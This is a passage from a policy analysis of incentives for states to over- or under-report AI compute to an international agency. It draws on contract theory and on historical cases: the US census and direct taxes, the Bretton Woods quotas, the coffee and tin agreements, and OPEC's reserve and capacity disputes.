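The model treats a state as a single actor that knows what it owns, but in practice companies own most of the chips. A company has to admit the inspectors and perhaps pay a share of the fee, but it gets no votes, so *a* is zero for the company. It therefore leans towards underreporting to its own government, even when the government would like to overstate to the agency. Under a baseline cap, it may lean towards overreporting if it expects to receive part of the national allowance.

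A government can also misreport unintentionally. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. If both governments honestly filled in declarations from their customs records, they would still disagree about more than $3 billion of hardware.

Governments know still less about one another. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses compute unless it makes providers identify their customers. The Federal Reserve left China out of its chart of planned AI clusters because there was too little information. A finance ministry calculating (1 − s)/D for its own country would have to guess D. That uncertainty may discourage overstating, since a government that can't tell how close it is to a veto can't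 be sure that six fake units will get it one. It also means the table's neat predictions are best read as tendencies.

### The theory of countervailing incentives

Economists have studied a closely related problem since the 1980s, and *Countervailing incentives in agency problems* (Sappington and Lewis, 1989) gave it its name. A regulator buys from a firm whose costs only the firm knows. The regulator offers a menu that sets an amount to produce and a payment for each cost the firm might report, and the firm may refuse the whole menu. In the ordinary version, the firm always wants to exaggerate its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, because a higher reported cost brings a higher payment. To get the truth, the regulator has to leave the firm some extra profit, called an information rent.

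Sappington and Lewis assumed that firms with a high marginal cost have a low fixed cost, which is the cost they bear however much they produce. A firm that exaggerates its marginal cost therefore also implies that its fixed cost is low, and the loss from the second claim offsets the gain from the first.

The mechanism is clearest with just two possible firms. In *The Theory of Incentives I*, Laffont and Martimort (2001) give the low-cost firm a better outside option, meaning it has more to gain from refusing the contract and doing something else. Suppose the regulator would ideally buy 10 units from a firm with a marginal cost of 1, and 6 units from a firm with a marginal cost of 2. The high-cost firm needs a payment of 12 to make its 6 units. A low-cost firm that posed as high-cost would collect that 12, spend 6 and keep 6. If the low-cost firm could earn U elsewhere, the regulator has to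 offer it 10 + U to make 10 units, and a high-cost firm that posed as low-cost would collect 10 + U and spend 20.

When U is below 6, the cheap firm gains by overstating its cost. When U is above 10, the expensive firm gains by understating its cost. Between 6 and 10, neither firm gains by lying, so the regulator learns the true costs and gets its ideal quantities while paying each firm only enough to make it sign. This middle range serves the same purpose as the truth condition, and it covers more than one value of U for a similar reason, which is that lying costs the firm money. The expensive firm that poses as cheap has to make 10 units at its own high cost.

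When firms' hidden costs span a range, the direction in which firms want to misreport can change within it. Aguirre and Beitia (2014), in *Countervailing Incentives in Adverse Selection Models*, give an exact condition for when it does. They take the arrangement the regulator would choose if it knew everything, and ask how a firm's profit, before any payment, would change if its hidden cost were slightly different. If that change is zero for some firm inside the range, firms on one side of it want to overstate and firms on the other side want to understate. If no such firm exists, all firms want to misreport in the same direction. The proof assumes that the effect either rises or falls steadily along the range, so it crosses zero at most once.

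In Sappington and Lewis's solution, the regulator gives all firms in the middle of the range the same contract, which economists call pooling. If every firm makes 10 units, and fixed cost falls from 47.5 to 40 to 27.5 as marginal cost rises from 1 to 2 to 3, total costs are 57.5, 60 and 57.5. A flat payment of 60 covers every firm's costs and leaves none with more than 2.5 of profit. Because the payment doesn't depend on the report, no firm has a reason to lie. An inflexible rule therefore costs the regulator little when the two hidden costs nearly cancel out. Outside the pooled range, the regulator asks firms with low marginal cost to make less than the ideal amount and firms with high marginal cost to make more, so that lying is less profitable.

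Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare (1995), in *On Countervailing Incentives*, showed that whether pooling occurs depends on the shape of the firm's utility. In the numbers above, fixed cost falls at an increasing rate as marginal cost rises, and Laffont and Martimort explain that this shape causes the pooling. If fixed cost falls quickly at first and then levels off, the regulator can offer each type of firm its own contract. Jullien (2000), in *Participation constraints in adverse selection models*, extended the analysis to outside options that vary with the hidden number in more general ways. He found that firms in the middle may earn no rent, or that the regulator may prefer not to deal with them, and he identified conditions under which every firm takes part. All this work assumed smooth functions. Martimort and Stole (2022), in *Participation constraints in discontinuous adverse selection models*,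 allowed for kinks and jumps, such as the cost of capacity that a supplier can add only in blocks. Voting thresholds and inspection steps are also jumps, so a designer who uses the theory should probably start from their version.

The point about direction applies well to states. When two motives conflict, some states will overstate their compute and others will understate it, and there may be a group in between with little reason to do either. The point about outside options is useful too. A state with a great deal of compute can do well outside the agency, so a rule that gets honest declarations by making membership unpleasant may drive it away.

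The solutions carry over less well. The theory has a single regulator that writes the menu, sticks to it and can pay firms to report honestly. An AI agency's members would write the rules themselves and could change them. The standard model also has one firm, whose payoff doesn't depend on what others report, whereas the value of a government's votes depends on what other governments declare. And a government has at least two secrets, how much compute it has and how much it cares about votes, while the central results deal with one. Problems with several secrets are much harder, and Aguirre and Beitia leave a general treatment to future research.

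A deeper difference is that the menu works without inspection, because a firm's true cost affects how much it likes each item. A high-cost firm is worse off when it has to make 10 units. In the basic declaration model, a state's true holdings don't affect how much it likes votes or dislikes fees, so no menu of votes and fees could induce states with different holdings to reveal them. The agency has to attach something that is worth more to a state that has the chips. Permission to run declared hardware is one candidate, because a state with 10 units gains nothing from a licence to run 60 unless it plans to buy more. The choice of unit might be another. *Creating countervailing incentives through the choice of instruments*, by Bontems and Bourgeon, compares contracts based on an agent's output with contracts based on its effort, which is similar to choosing between counting chips and metering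 their use.

The theory also usually assumes that lying is equally possible in both directions, which is doubtful for chips. Krähmer and Strausz (2024), in *Unidirectional Incentive Compatibility*, study agents who can lie in only one direction. In one of their examples, the authorities can expose a taxpayer who exaggerates their wealth by asking to see the accounts. They find that under countervailing incentives, a regulator always does strictly better if it can rule out lies in one direction, and can stop asking some firms for more than the ideal amount. An agency could likewise ask a state that claims 18 units to show all 18, but this check wouldn't catch a state that hides 5 units. If inspectors can reliably expose overstatement, f becomes very large and the upper half of the truth condition holds automatically, leaving only a − b ≥ −h. In the three-state example, any b up to 5.5 would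 then keep Large, Medium and Small honest, even with h at 1.5. The agency could then focus on keeping obligations light enough, or votes valuable enough, that Large doesn't want to hide anything.

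## Testing whether opposite interests cancel out

James Madison made the oldest well-known argument for letting one figure set both a benefit and a burden, while the states were deciding whether to ratify the US Constitution. The Constitution gave each state seats in the House of Representatives according to its population and divided direct taxes by the same count. Congress sets the total a direct tax should raise and then splits it among the states by population, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Taxing Power* (2024).

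In *The Federalist 54* (February 1788), Madison mostly discusses whether enslaved people should count towards seats, and he turns to the accuracy of the census only in the last paragraph. He writes that accuracy would depend heavily on the goodwill of the states, so they should have as little reason as possible "to swell or to reduce" their numbers. States would exaggerate a count that decided only seats and be tempted to understate one that decided only taxes. Since the count decided both, he expected the two interests to balance each other and make the states impartial.

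Opposite interests cancel out only if states want more seats and less tax, one count decides both, and the two wishes are about equally strong. Madison also assumes that the states can influence the count. Historical evidence supports him well on what states wanted, but not on whether they wanted both about equally.

### Before and after seats were at stake

Under the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that preceded the Constitution, Congress could not tax anyone. It asked the states for money in proportion to the value of their land. In March 1783 a committee proposed using population instead, and Congress had to decide what fraction of the enslaved population to count. The count would affect only what each state was asked to pay, because every state had one vote whatever its size.

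*Elliot's Debates, Volume 5* records the ratios delegates proposed on 28 March. Wolcott of Connecticut and three delegates from Massachusetts wanted four enslaved people to count as three free ones. Carroll of Maryland wanted four to count as one. Rutledge of South Carolina thought counting three as one was fair but would accept two as one. Those who wanted enslaved people to count for more argued that they cost less to feed and clothe than free people, and that the southern states had a warmer climate and larger exports. Their opponents replied that people with no interest in their own labour did as little of it as possible. When Congress voted on counting three enslaved people as two free ones, Maryland, Virginia and both Carolinas voted no.

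Madison then proposed three-fifths. Congress accepted this, struck it out the same day and restored it on 1 April by eight states to one, according to CSAC's *Amendment to Share Expenses According to Population* (2024), from a documentary history of the Constitution. According to Madison, both sides had given up on getting a better rate. The amendment never took effect, because the Articles required all thirteen states to ratify it and only eleven had done so by 1788.

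At the Constitutional Convention in 1787, the count also determined seats, and the two sides switched positions on how fully to count enslaved people. James Wilson of Pennsylvania moved to use the 1783 tax ratio for representation, as Teaching American History's *Debates in the Constitutional Convention* records. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts objected that representation was not based on property, so he saw no reason to count people whom the South treated as property. Four years earlier, delegates from his state had wanted to count them at three-quarters. In 1787, Southern delegates would have been pleased to count them in full, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Three-fifths Clause*.

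These reversals are good evidence that states wanted more seats and less tax. But delegates were arguing openly about the counting rule, and nobody had falsified a census. They changed their minds about which rule was right when it was used to decide something else.

The link between seats and taxes also seems to have had little to do with census accuracy at first. Gouverneur Morris, who proposed it at the Convention, said he meant it only "as a bridge to assist us over a certain gulph" (quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Essay No. 9*). Johnson argues in the 1998 law article *Apportionment of Direct Taxes* that the tax rule entered the Constitution solely to help settle the slave states' power in Congress. If so, a more reliable census was a side benefit that Madison pointed out afterwards.

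### Seats every decade, taxes hardly ever

Virginia shows how much was at stake on each side. *A Century of Population Growth*, a history by Rossiter, the chief clerk of the Census Bureau, gives the state 747,610 inhabitants in 1790, of whom 292,627 were enslaved. After that census, Congress created a House of 105 seats, and in 1798 it imposed its first apportioned tax, of $2 million. The table applies three possible counting rules to the 1790 figures for all the states, without rounding seats to whole numbers.

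| An enslaved person counts as | Virginia's share | Seats out of 105 | Part of the 1798 tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.2% | 14.9 | $284,000 |
| 3/5 | 17.4% | 18.3 | $349,000 |
| 1 | 19.2% | 20.2 | $384,000 |

The three-fifths rule gave Virginia about three more seats for ten years than it would have had if only free people were counted. In return, Virginia owed a one-time additional sum of about $64,000.

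A state could also have gained seats at little cost by overstating its population. Congress chose a ratio of one House seat for every 33,000 persons, according to Mount Vernon's *First United States Census 1790*. The 1798 tax came to about 55 cents per counted person, so adding 33,000 nonexistent people to its count would have cost Virginia about $18,000. Spread over the decade, that is $1,800 a year for one more vote in a House that oversaw about $9 million of annual spending. The value of a seat to Virginia is hard to estimate, but it was probably more than $1,800 a year.

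Later taxes did little to restore the balance. A historian quoted by the blogger elektratig (2006) lists direct taxes of $2 million in 1798, $3 million in 1813, $6 million in 1814 and $3 million in 1815, and no others in some seventy years. The last apportioned direct tax followed in 1861. The first four total $14 million, less than the $15 million that customs duties brought in during 1820 alone, according to figures in Hungerford's *U.S. Federal Government Revenues* (2006). The censuses of 1800, 1820, 1830 and 1840 each changed the allocation of seats, but Congress imposed no direct tax in the decade after any of them.

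Hungerford also shows that the burden rose and fell quickly. Internal taxes of all kinds, including excises on goods such as whiskey, supplied about 0.01% of federal revenue in 1811, almost 30% in 1815 and less than 1% by 1819. Congress used them when war cut off trade and dropped them when customs revenue recovered.

Direct taxes were rare partly because the apportionment rule made them very unfair. Johnson gives the example of a tax on carriages. If New York and Virginia have equal populations, they owe equal amounts. But if New York has 1,000 carriages and Virginia has 100, the tax on each Virginian carriage must be ten times as high. The early Supreme Court avoided such results by deciding that a carriage tax wasn't a direct tax, which left even fewer taxes to apportion by the census. After Thomas Jefferson became president in 1801, Congress repealed the existing direct and excise taxes,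 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tariffs and Federal Finances* (2025).

Madison's argument depends on what states expected when they reported their populations, and they wouldn't have known all this in advance. Historians disagree about what people expected. elektratig (2007), in *Direct Taxes and the Three-Fifths Clause II*, summarises Robin Einhorn's book *American Taxation, American Slavery* as showing that the tax half of the bargain was a sham and that everyone at the Convention knew it. Johnson argues that the Founders did expect Congress to use direct taxes, and that giving it the power to tax internally was a major purpose of the Constitution. If he is right, fear of taxes might have discouraged a state from overstating its population in 1790, but it could hardly have done so in 1830, after fifteen years without a direct tax.

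An obligation also has to be collected to offset the incentive to overstate, since a state that doesn't intend to pay its bill has no need to understate its population. In 1786, under the old system of requests to the states, Congress asked for $3.8 million and received $663, a figure the Congressional Research Service takes from another work by Johnson.

### Who took the census

Madison's argument was about states that might distort a count, but the states did not conduct the census of 1790. Earlier experience had discouraged leaving the count to them. During the Revolutionary War, Congress asked the colonies to count their inhabitants so that it could divide responsibility for $3 million of paper money. The count would bring the colonies only a burden. Massachusetts and Rhode Island complied in 1776, but most of the others sent no figure, according to Rossiter. A compute agency should expect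 missing declarations as well as low ones.

Federal marshals and their assistants conducted the 1790 census under oath. Anyone aged 16 or over who refused to give a true account could be fined $20, and officials faced penalties for neglecting their duties. Each assistant had to post a signed copy of the local results in two public places, where neighbours could look for mistakes. Two years after *The Federalist 54*, Madison wanted checks as well as a balance of interests, and he asked the House to approve a more detailed form, partly as "a check on the officers". He said a false return would be easier to discover if the total could be divided into parts.

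The 1790 census counted about 3.9 million people, which disappointed leaders who had hoped for as many as five million. In *Letter from George Washington to Gouverneur Morris* (July 1791), Washington wrote that his earlier estimate had been too high because members of Congress had exaggerated the size of their own states. But he was also sure that the count was too low. He blamed religious objections to submitting lists, negligent officers, and householders who hid people because they thought the census was the basis for a tax.

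In letters quoted by Rossiter, Jefferson called the census's omissions "very great" and guessed that the true population was about 4.1 million, which would mean the census had missed about 4%. Neither he nor Washington had a second count to check the census against, and both hoped it would impress Europe, so they may have been too ready to believe that it had missed people.

Washington's letter suggests a difficulty that Madison didn't address. Some people hoped for a large population count, and others feared one. A congressman gained influence if his state was populous. A farmer would hardly notice another seat in the House but might well notice a tax, and it was the farmer's answer that went on the census form. Companies that own AI chips are in the farmer's position, because they would report the compute and might well notice the obligations more than the votes.

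The first census therefore can't show whether balancing works. Its errors seem to have come mostly from suspicious householders and the practical problems of a badly paid job. In South Carolina, the grand jury charged six people who wouldn't report their families, and one assistant fled to St Augustine with all his returns. Even if the final figures had been perfect, no one could separate the effect of opposite interests from that of the oaths, fines and public lists.

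### Fund quotas and Bank subscriptions

The Bretton Woods conference of July 1944 allows a closer comparison because delegations from the same 44 countries created both the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank there and negotiated a figure for each within three weeks.

A country's IMF quota set its votes, its contribution and how much it could borrow, as it still does today. According to the IMF's *Money Has to Grow*, members pay only about a quarter of their quota in widely usable money and the rest in their own currency, so the burden is lighter than the size of the quota suggests. A World Bank subscription also gave a country votes and made it liable for part of the losses if borrowers defaulted, but a country could apply for loans without taking a large subscription.

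Members would normally pay the whole Fund quota when they joined, but only 20% of the Bank subscription unless the Bank needed more to cover defaults. New Zealand's quota and subscription were £15.6 million each, so its initial payment to the Bank would have been £3.1 million.

Delegations tended to want a larger Fund quota and a smaller Bank subscription than they were offered. The Fund quota determined how much help a country could get, while the Bank subscription determined how much responsibility it accepted. Mandeng (2024), in *Bretton Woods*, also says that countries tried to get the largest Fund quota they could.

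The diaries of Henry Morgenthau, the US Treasury Secretary, include minutes of an American meeting on 19 July about the Bank. In *Diary, Book 756* (1944), the officials report that the Latin American countries had agreed to subscribe 60% of their Fund quotas and that several European countries wanted reductions. Some of the figures under discussion, in millions of dollars, were:

| Country | Fund quota | Bank subscription |
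|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,750 | 3,000 to 3,100 |
| Soviet Union | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Egypt | 45 | 35 |
| Greece | 40 | 25 |

A larger figure brought more votes in both institutions, so the wish for influence can't explain the difference. The net incentive was positive for the Fund, where a larger figure also brought access to money, and negative for the Bank in most countries. The two institutions differed in other ways too, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, but it suggests that governments cared a good deal about benefits other than votes.

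The United States was the main exception. Harry Dexter White, its chief negotiator on the Fund, argued that the country could take a larger part of the Bank, though he would have been very reluctant to do the same in the Fund. He reasoned that borrowers would spend most of the Bank's money on American exports, and that other countries would share the risk on loans that mostly came from American investors. Prestige also mattered. When the officials considered reducing the subscriptions of China and India, they immediately faced what one of them called "the question of standing".

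White also admitted that the Bank should have had its own formula, based mainly on national income. The conference reused the Fund figures to avoid negotiating twice, which is a good reason to use one number for two purposes but doesn't make the number more accurate.

### What the Soviet Union asked for

The Soviet Union wanted a large Fund quota, and the Americans were willing to grant one for political reasons. According to minutes quoted by Mandeng, one US delegate said it was well worth giving the Soviet Union a much larger quota than it would otherwise be entitled to, because the Allies needed the Soviets to win the war. The same delegate thought the war with Japan justified giving China a larger quota than India, though trade alone would not.

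Soviet delegates pushed for a smaller subscription to the Bank. On 19 July they said they could subscribe $1 billion without further authority from Moscow. The Kaikoura Star's *Would Bank Plan* (1944) reports that Morgenthau announced at the closing dinner that the Soviet Union would subscribe $1.2 billion instead of $900 million. Conway's *How Russia bossed the room at Bretton Woods* quotes John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, complaining that the Soviets had obtained "too large a quota in the Fund", too small a contribution to the Bank and a reduced payment in gold.

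The delegation also opposed rules that would make members report their gold holdings and other economic statistics. It lost that argument, according to the Swiss Derivatives Review's *Bretton Woods Transcripts Discovered* (2013). The Soviet Union joined neither institution.

A government can evidently want a large share, a small bill and no scrutiny at once. Because the Fund and the Bank had separate figures, Soviet delegates could ask for a larger one in the Fund and a smaller one in the Bank. A single figure for both would have forced them to choose. This is probably the best argument for a tie like Madison's, though it concerns bargaining more than accuracy.

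Asking for a larger quota is different from submitting false data. Quotas at Bretton Woods were negotiated, and all the participants knew that politics had influenced them. The conference shows whether governments wanted larger or smaller quotas, but not how much they would have falsified their statistics to get them. Even the Soviet position on gold was a refusal to report, not a false report.

A compute agency would face both bargaining and overstatement. A government is bargaining if it demands a generous conversion rate for its own chips, and overstating if it reports 100,000 chips but owns 60,000. Inspectors can catch the overstatement, but only the members who write the rules can refuse the generous rate.

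### What a balance can save, and when it fails

Suppose the votes from one more declared unit are worth $80 a year to a government. If the declaration carried no obligations, the agency would need an expected loss of at least $80 a year to stop the government from faking a unit. If declaring the unit also costs $70 a year in fees and inspections, an expected loss of $10 is enough. The agency could then inspect much less often or set much smaller penalties, which would help if inspections are slow and governments resist fines.

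If members use the votes every year but impose the obligations only one year in ten, the average burden falls to $7, the net incentive rises to $73, and nearly all the saving disappears. This is roughly what happened with direct taxes. It could easily happen in an agency whose members set its fees, since they could vote to suspend the fees and still keep their votes. Shares of power tend to last. Mandeng notes that Japan still had a slightly larger IMF quota than China in 2024, although China's economy was more than four times as large. A designer who relies on a balance should therefore make the obligations recur as long as the votes do and make them hard to waive.

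Even a permanent and exact balance would need light checks behind it, since an indifferent government has no reason to be accurate.

A single balance between votes and obligations is also unlikely to suit every member, as in the three-state example. At Bretton Woods, the same kind of subscription was too large for Greece and too small for the United States.

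## Learning from contested entitlements: coffee, tin and oil

Commodity agreements have often used a national figure to decide how much each member may sell, and governments usually care more about that limit than about votes. Coffee exporters had to let outsiders measure their stocks, tin producers reported what their mines produced, and oil exporters are currently arguing with a consultant about how much they could pump. A larger figure added almost nothing to a coffee or oil exporter's obligations but a good deal to a tin producer's, so tin is the closest commodity parallel to a compute declaration with heavy obligations.

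### Counting sacks of coffee

The International Coffee Organization brought together exporting and importing countries to steady the price of coffee, mainly by limiting how much exporters could sell to the importing members. Under the United Nations' *International Coffee Agreement, 1983* (1983), exporters shared 1,000 votes and importers another 1,000. Each country had up to five basic votes. Most exporters received their remaining votes in proportion to their average exports to importing members over the previous four calendar years. No country could hold more than 400 votes. Members funded the organisation's budget in proportion to their votes, so a country with 100 of the 2,000 votes paid 5%.

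Export quotas were calculated separately. The organisation's council set a total for the year and reserved a small part of it for minor exporters. From October 1984 it had to divide at least 70% of the remainder according to "basic quotas", which needed separate two-thirds votes of exporters and importers. It divided the rest in proportion to the coffee each exporter had in storage. The 1976 agreement had used the same split.

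An exporter's budget contribution was tiny compared with the value of its quota. Suppose the organisation spends $5 million a year, the total quota is 50 million bags, and coffee sells for 20 cents a pound more in member countries than elsewhere. A bag holds about 132 pounds, so an extra percentage point of the quota, or 500,000 bags, is worth about $13 million a year. If the exporter's share of sales also rises by one point, it eventually gains eight or nine votes, for which it pays about $21,000 a year. Even with a budget ten times as large, the extra quota would be worth about sixty times the extra contribution. Tying contributions to votes therefore did little to keep exporters' figures down.

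Stocks were the easiest figure to inflate. On the same assumptions, about 14 million bags of quota depend on stocks. If all the exporters concerned hold 60 million bags and one holds 6 million, it gets 10% of that quota. If it declares another million bags that don't exist, its share rises to 11.5% and it gains about 208,000 bags of quota, worth about $5.5 million a year. An exporter could also gain by growing and storing more coffee than it could sell, and no inspector could object to that. The agreement limited the gain from both false and real stocks by capping any country's share of this part of the quota at 40%.

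The agreement counted only verified coffee, to keep exporters from inventing stocks. The council had to measure each exporter's stocks every year, and exporters had to help. Because a larger stock brought only benefits, inspectors could concentrate on overstatement and ask each government to show them the sacks it claimed.

The exporters paid for the inspections through a special fund. A committee of exporters managed the fund, and the exporters approved its budget by a two-thirds majority. It seems unwise to let governments control their inspectors' budget, but every exporter had a reason to want its rivals inspected, since a million falsely declared bags in one country would take quota from all the others. Members of a compute agency would have a similar reason to want one another's declarations checked if votes depended on shares of a total.

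The importing countries kept a second set of records, so their customs offices could contradict an exporter's account of what it had sold. Every shipment needed a certificate of origin from an agency that the organisation had approved, and while quotas were in effect, importing members had to turn away coffee without one. An exporter that exceeded its quarterly quota had 110% of the excess deducted from its later quotas. After a third offence, it also lost its votes until the council had decided whether to expel it, but still had to pay its budget contribution.

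The coffee agreement even had a rule against claiming too much and then failing to deliver. An exporter that expected to fall short of its quota had to declare this within the first six months of the coffee year, so that others could sell the difference. If it did not, the council added the missing amount to the next year's total and gave it only to exporters that had no undeclared shortfalls. A compute agency could adapt this rule for planned data centres, so that states that announce capacity and never build it lose out to states whose forecasts were honest.

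The certificates left one large gap. Sales to countries outside the agreement didn't count against a quota, so an exporter with too much coffee could sell it there cheaply, and a trader could then try to bring it back into a member country at the higher price. The agreement let the council make rules and penalties for such re-exports, so its drafters evidently expected them. The treaty shows that they wanted to prevent both re-exports and false stock counts, but it is much weaker evidence of how common either was.

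Accurate stock counts also did not settle the largest dispute, because most of the quota depended on shares that members had to negotiate. Under the agreement, quotas would lapse if the council failed to set those shares in time. Export quotas ended in July 1989, when members could not agree on a new distribution.

### Tin and the buffer stock

Tin producers had more reason to worry about a large figure. Witzig, in *Operation of the International Tin Agreement*, written for the US Bureau of Mines, explains that small changes in the supply of or demand for tin cause large changes in its price. From 1956 the International Tin Council tried to steady the price with a buffer stock, whose manager bought tin when it was cheap and sold it when it was expensive. The Council could also limit exports.

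The United Nations' *Fifth International Tin Agreement* (1976) gave each producing country a percentage that followed its output. It based a producer's membership on its domestic mine production, or on its exports if it used a lot of its own tin. The percentage determined the country's votes, its share of permitted exports and its compulsory contribution to the buffer stock. A government that wanted more votes and exports therefore had to contribute more metal or money.

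In July 1960, Malaya had 38.2% of the producers' votes, Indonesia 19% and Bolivia 18.4%, while the Belgian Congo, Thailand and Nigeria shared the rest. Bolivia's share had fallen by almost a percentage point since the year before. The council had limited exports for that quarter to 37,500 tons, so each percentage point let a country export about 375 tons. Producers had to contribute 25,000 tons of tin, or its value in cash, to the first agreement's buffer stock, so each point also obliged a country to contribute 250 tons.

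This was a large sum, unlike a coffee exporter's budget contribution, but the producer paid it once and could expect to get at least some of it back when the agreement ended. Suppose a producer makes a 20% profit on each ton and could earn 8% a year on its money elsewhere. A percentage point then brings a profit worth 300 tons in a year of export limits. If the contribution is returned in full, it costs the equivalent of 20 tons a year. If all of it is lost over five years, it costs about 70 tons a year.

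In years without export limits, producers could sell as much as they liked, so the only benefit of a larger percentage was more votes. On these figures, and ignoring votes, a producer that expects to get its money back should want a larger percentage if it expects limits in at least one year in fifteen. If it expects to lose all the money, the threshold rises to nearly one year in four. A government that expected high prices, and therefore few limits, might reasonably have preferred a smaller percentage. The American experience with direct taxes was the reverse, since states had the benefit of their seats permanently and were rarely taxed.

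Production figures depended on tin producers, whom Witzig describes as mostly either small individual operators or large mines that governments often owned. A small miner had no use for the country's votes but could lose sales when the government limited exports. In the early 1980s, while strict limits were in force, smugglers took tin ore out of South-East Asian member countries, much of it through Singapore, avoiding both the limits and the export taxes.

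Suppose a country mines 30,000 tons of tin and smugglers take 3,000 of them. If the other producers report 70,000 tons, the country's recorded share is 27.8% instead of 30%. This reduces its votes, its permitted exports and its buffer-stock contribution. Its government may have wanted the larger share and reported every ton it knew about. The figure is too low because private sellers had a stronger and simpler incentive than the state did. The smuggled tin also lowers the price that all the producers have paid to support.

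The agreement had detailed rules for subtracting imports, which were meant to stop countries from counting foreign tin as their own exports. For most other information, the council relied on what members supplied. Members had to provide data on production, trade and stocks "to the fullest extent possible", with an exception for national security. Such an exception could cover many more buildings in an agreement about AI chips.

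The tin council could borrow to fund its buffer stock, and in October 1985 it ran out of money while trying to hold up the price. It owed banks and metal traders hundreds of millions of pounds, and the English courts later held that member states were not liable for its debts. A producer's percentage had determined what it contributed to the stock but not what it would pay if the stock failed, so the obligation was weaker than it looked. An agency that relies on financial contributions to discourage overstatement should decide in advance who covers its losses.

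### OPEC's reserves in the 1980s

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) began setting production quotas for its members in the early 1980s. Over the next few years, several of them announced that they had far more oil than previously reported. The figures below, in billions of barrels, are rounded from the statistics BP used to publish annually. Other publications date some of the increases a year or two later.

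| Country | Year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 1984 | 67 | 93 |
| United Arab Emirates | 1986 | 33 | 97 |
| Iran | 1986 | 59 | 93 |
| Iraq | 1987 | 72 | 100 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1988 | 170 | 255 |

Together these countries raised their reported reserves from about 400 billion barrels to about 640 billion. Sceptics argue that the countries wanted larger quotas, since OPEC members had discussed using reserves to help decide how much each could produce. The increases came close together, without discoveries large enough to explain them. In several countries the new figure then hardly changed for years, even though they kept pumping oil.

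Defenders of the figures reply that the old ones were too low. Foreign companies made many of those estimates before producing countries took control of their industries in the 1970s, and the companies counted cautiously. Better methods can also recover more oil from a known field. In 2019 Saudi Arabia published an audit by the American consultancy DeGolyer and MacNaughton that put its reserves slightly above the official figure. The audit is good evidence for the Saudi total, but not for the other four.

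Both accounts could be right. Old estimates may have been too low for years, and quotas may have given governments a reason to correct them all at once, perhaps by more than the evidence justified. Still, OPEC never adopted a formula that automatically turned reserves into quotas. Members negotiated their quotas, and a large reserve figure was at most a useful argument. The episode suggests that governments will revise a figure upwards even if doing so only might benefit them, particularly when nobody checks the figure and raising it has no downside.

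### Asking a consultant how much a country can pump

OPEC now coordinates production with Russia and other exporters in a group called OPEC+, which had 21 members in late 2026. For the 2027 quotas, the group decided to assess every country's maximum sustainable capacity instead of relying on members' own claims. Ministers approved the assessment procedure in November 2025, according to an OPEC statement reprinted by Euro-Petrole. The result would serve as a reference for each country's baseline, from which the group calculates that country's quota.

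According to Argus' *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025), OPEC defines maximum sustainable capacity as the average amount of crude oil per day that a country could reach within 90 days and sustain for a full year, including planned maintenance. A single day of record output therefore doesn't count, nor does a field that will take two years to develop. But an assessor has to judge how a country's wells would behave at a rate they may never have reached. The Saudi energy minister said the process "rewards those who invest in their upstream", meaning oil exploration and production, and that it would take account of planned drilling and new projects. A government with ambitious plans thus had a reason to present them as nearly finished.

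The consultant was again DeGolyer and MacNaughton, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* (2026). Argus reports separate arrangements for Russia, Venezuela and Iran, which were all under sanctions. A firm from outside the United States would assess Russia and Venezuela. Iran's capacity would be its average production from August to October 2026, as estimated by publications including Argus.

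Two members would therefore have a different assessor, and a third would have a different definition. Ministers chose the months for measuring Iran's production before the United States and Israel attacked the country in February 2026. Unless the group changed the rule, Iran's figure would measure what it produced during a war, while other countries' figures would measure what they could produce.

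The plan was to finish by September 2026 and to repeat the exercise every year. In June, ministers again stressed the importance of completing it, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *41st OPEC and non-OPEC Ministerial Meeting*, and set their next meeting for 29 November. By mid-November OPEC's secretary-general, Haitham Al Ghais, was praising "an independent and objective process", but some members were disputing its results.

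### Iraq's 300,000 barrels

Iraq objected that the consultant's assessment was too low. The Reuters report *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) puts the preliminary assessment at 4.9 million barrels a day. The Hürriyet article, citing Bloomberg, puts it at 5 million and Iraq's claim at 5.2 million. The assessment was therefore 200,000 to 300,000 barrels a day, or about 4 to 6%, below Iraq's claim. Kazakhstan also disputed its result as too low.

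Those small percentages amount to a lot of oil. Associated Press' *Major OPEC+ members end meeting without disclosing 2027 production targets* (2026) gives a price of $90.84 a barrel for 27 November. At that price, 300,000 barrels a day would bring in almost $10 billion a year. Iraq would gain less than that from the higher assessment, because a quota can be lower than capacity, extra oil tends to lower the price, and the war had largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, on which Iraq depends for exports. But even a small fraction of that sum would make the assessment worth disputing at length with a consultant.

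Iraq also seems to have wanted more than a correction. Reuters' *Iraq considers suspending Opec membership* (2026) reports that it was in talks to raise its quota to 5.9 million barrels a day, well above the capacity it reportedly claimed. The two numbers come from different reports and may refer to different dates, and Iraq was expecting investment from American oil companies. But if both numbers are right, an accurate assessment of Iraq's present capacity would not have satisfied it.

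Other members could find reasons to contest a low figure too. Russia produced 8.4 million barrels a day in October against a quota of almost 10 million, according to the Hürriyet article. In the same article, Jorge León, an analyst at Rystad Energy, observed that any country producing too little can plausibly say the problem is temporary. The consultant can't disprove this claim by measuring current output, because the definition covers what a country could produce under conditions that don't currently exist.

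On 29 November the group accepted the outcome of the assessment "as a reference for determining 2027 production baselines", according to OPEC's statement, quoted in Sputnik's *Several OPEC+ States to Hold Extra Consultations to Assess Output Capacity* (2026). OPEC added that some countries had asked for further discussions with the consultants, which are to end by March 2027. The group postponed its decision on baselines to 6 June 2027, or earlier if market conditions allow, according to Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026). León commented that the group had "bought time rather than resolved its problems".

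Astakhova and colleagues report that existing production targets stayed in force and that delegates expected them to last through the first quarter of 2027. Any member with a generous old figure gained from the delay. Argus had reported that the next annual assessment would begin in March 2027, so countries could still be disputing the first one when the consultants started the second.

### The threat to leave

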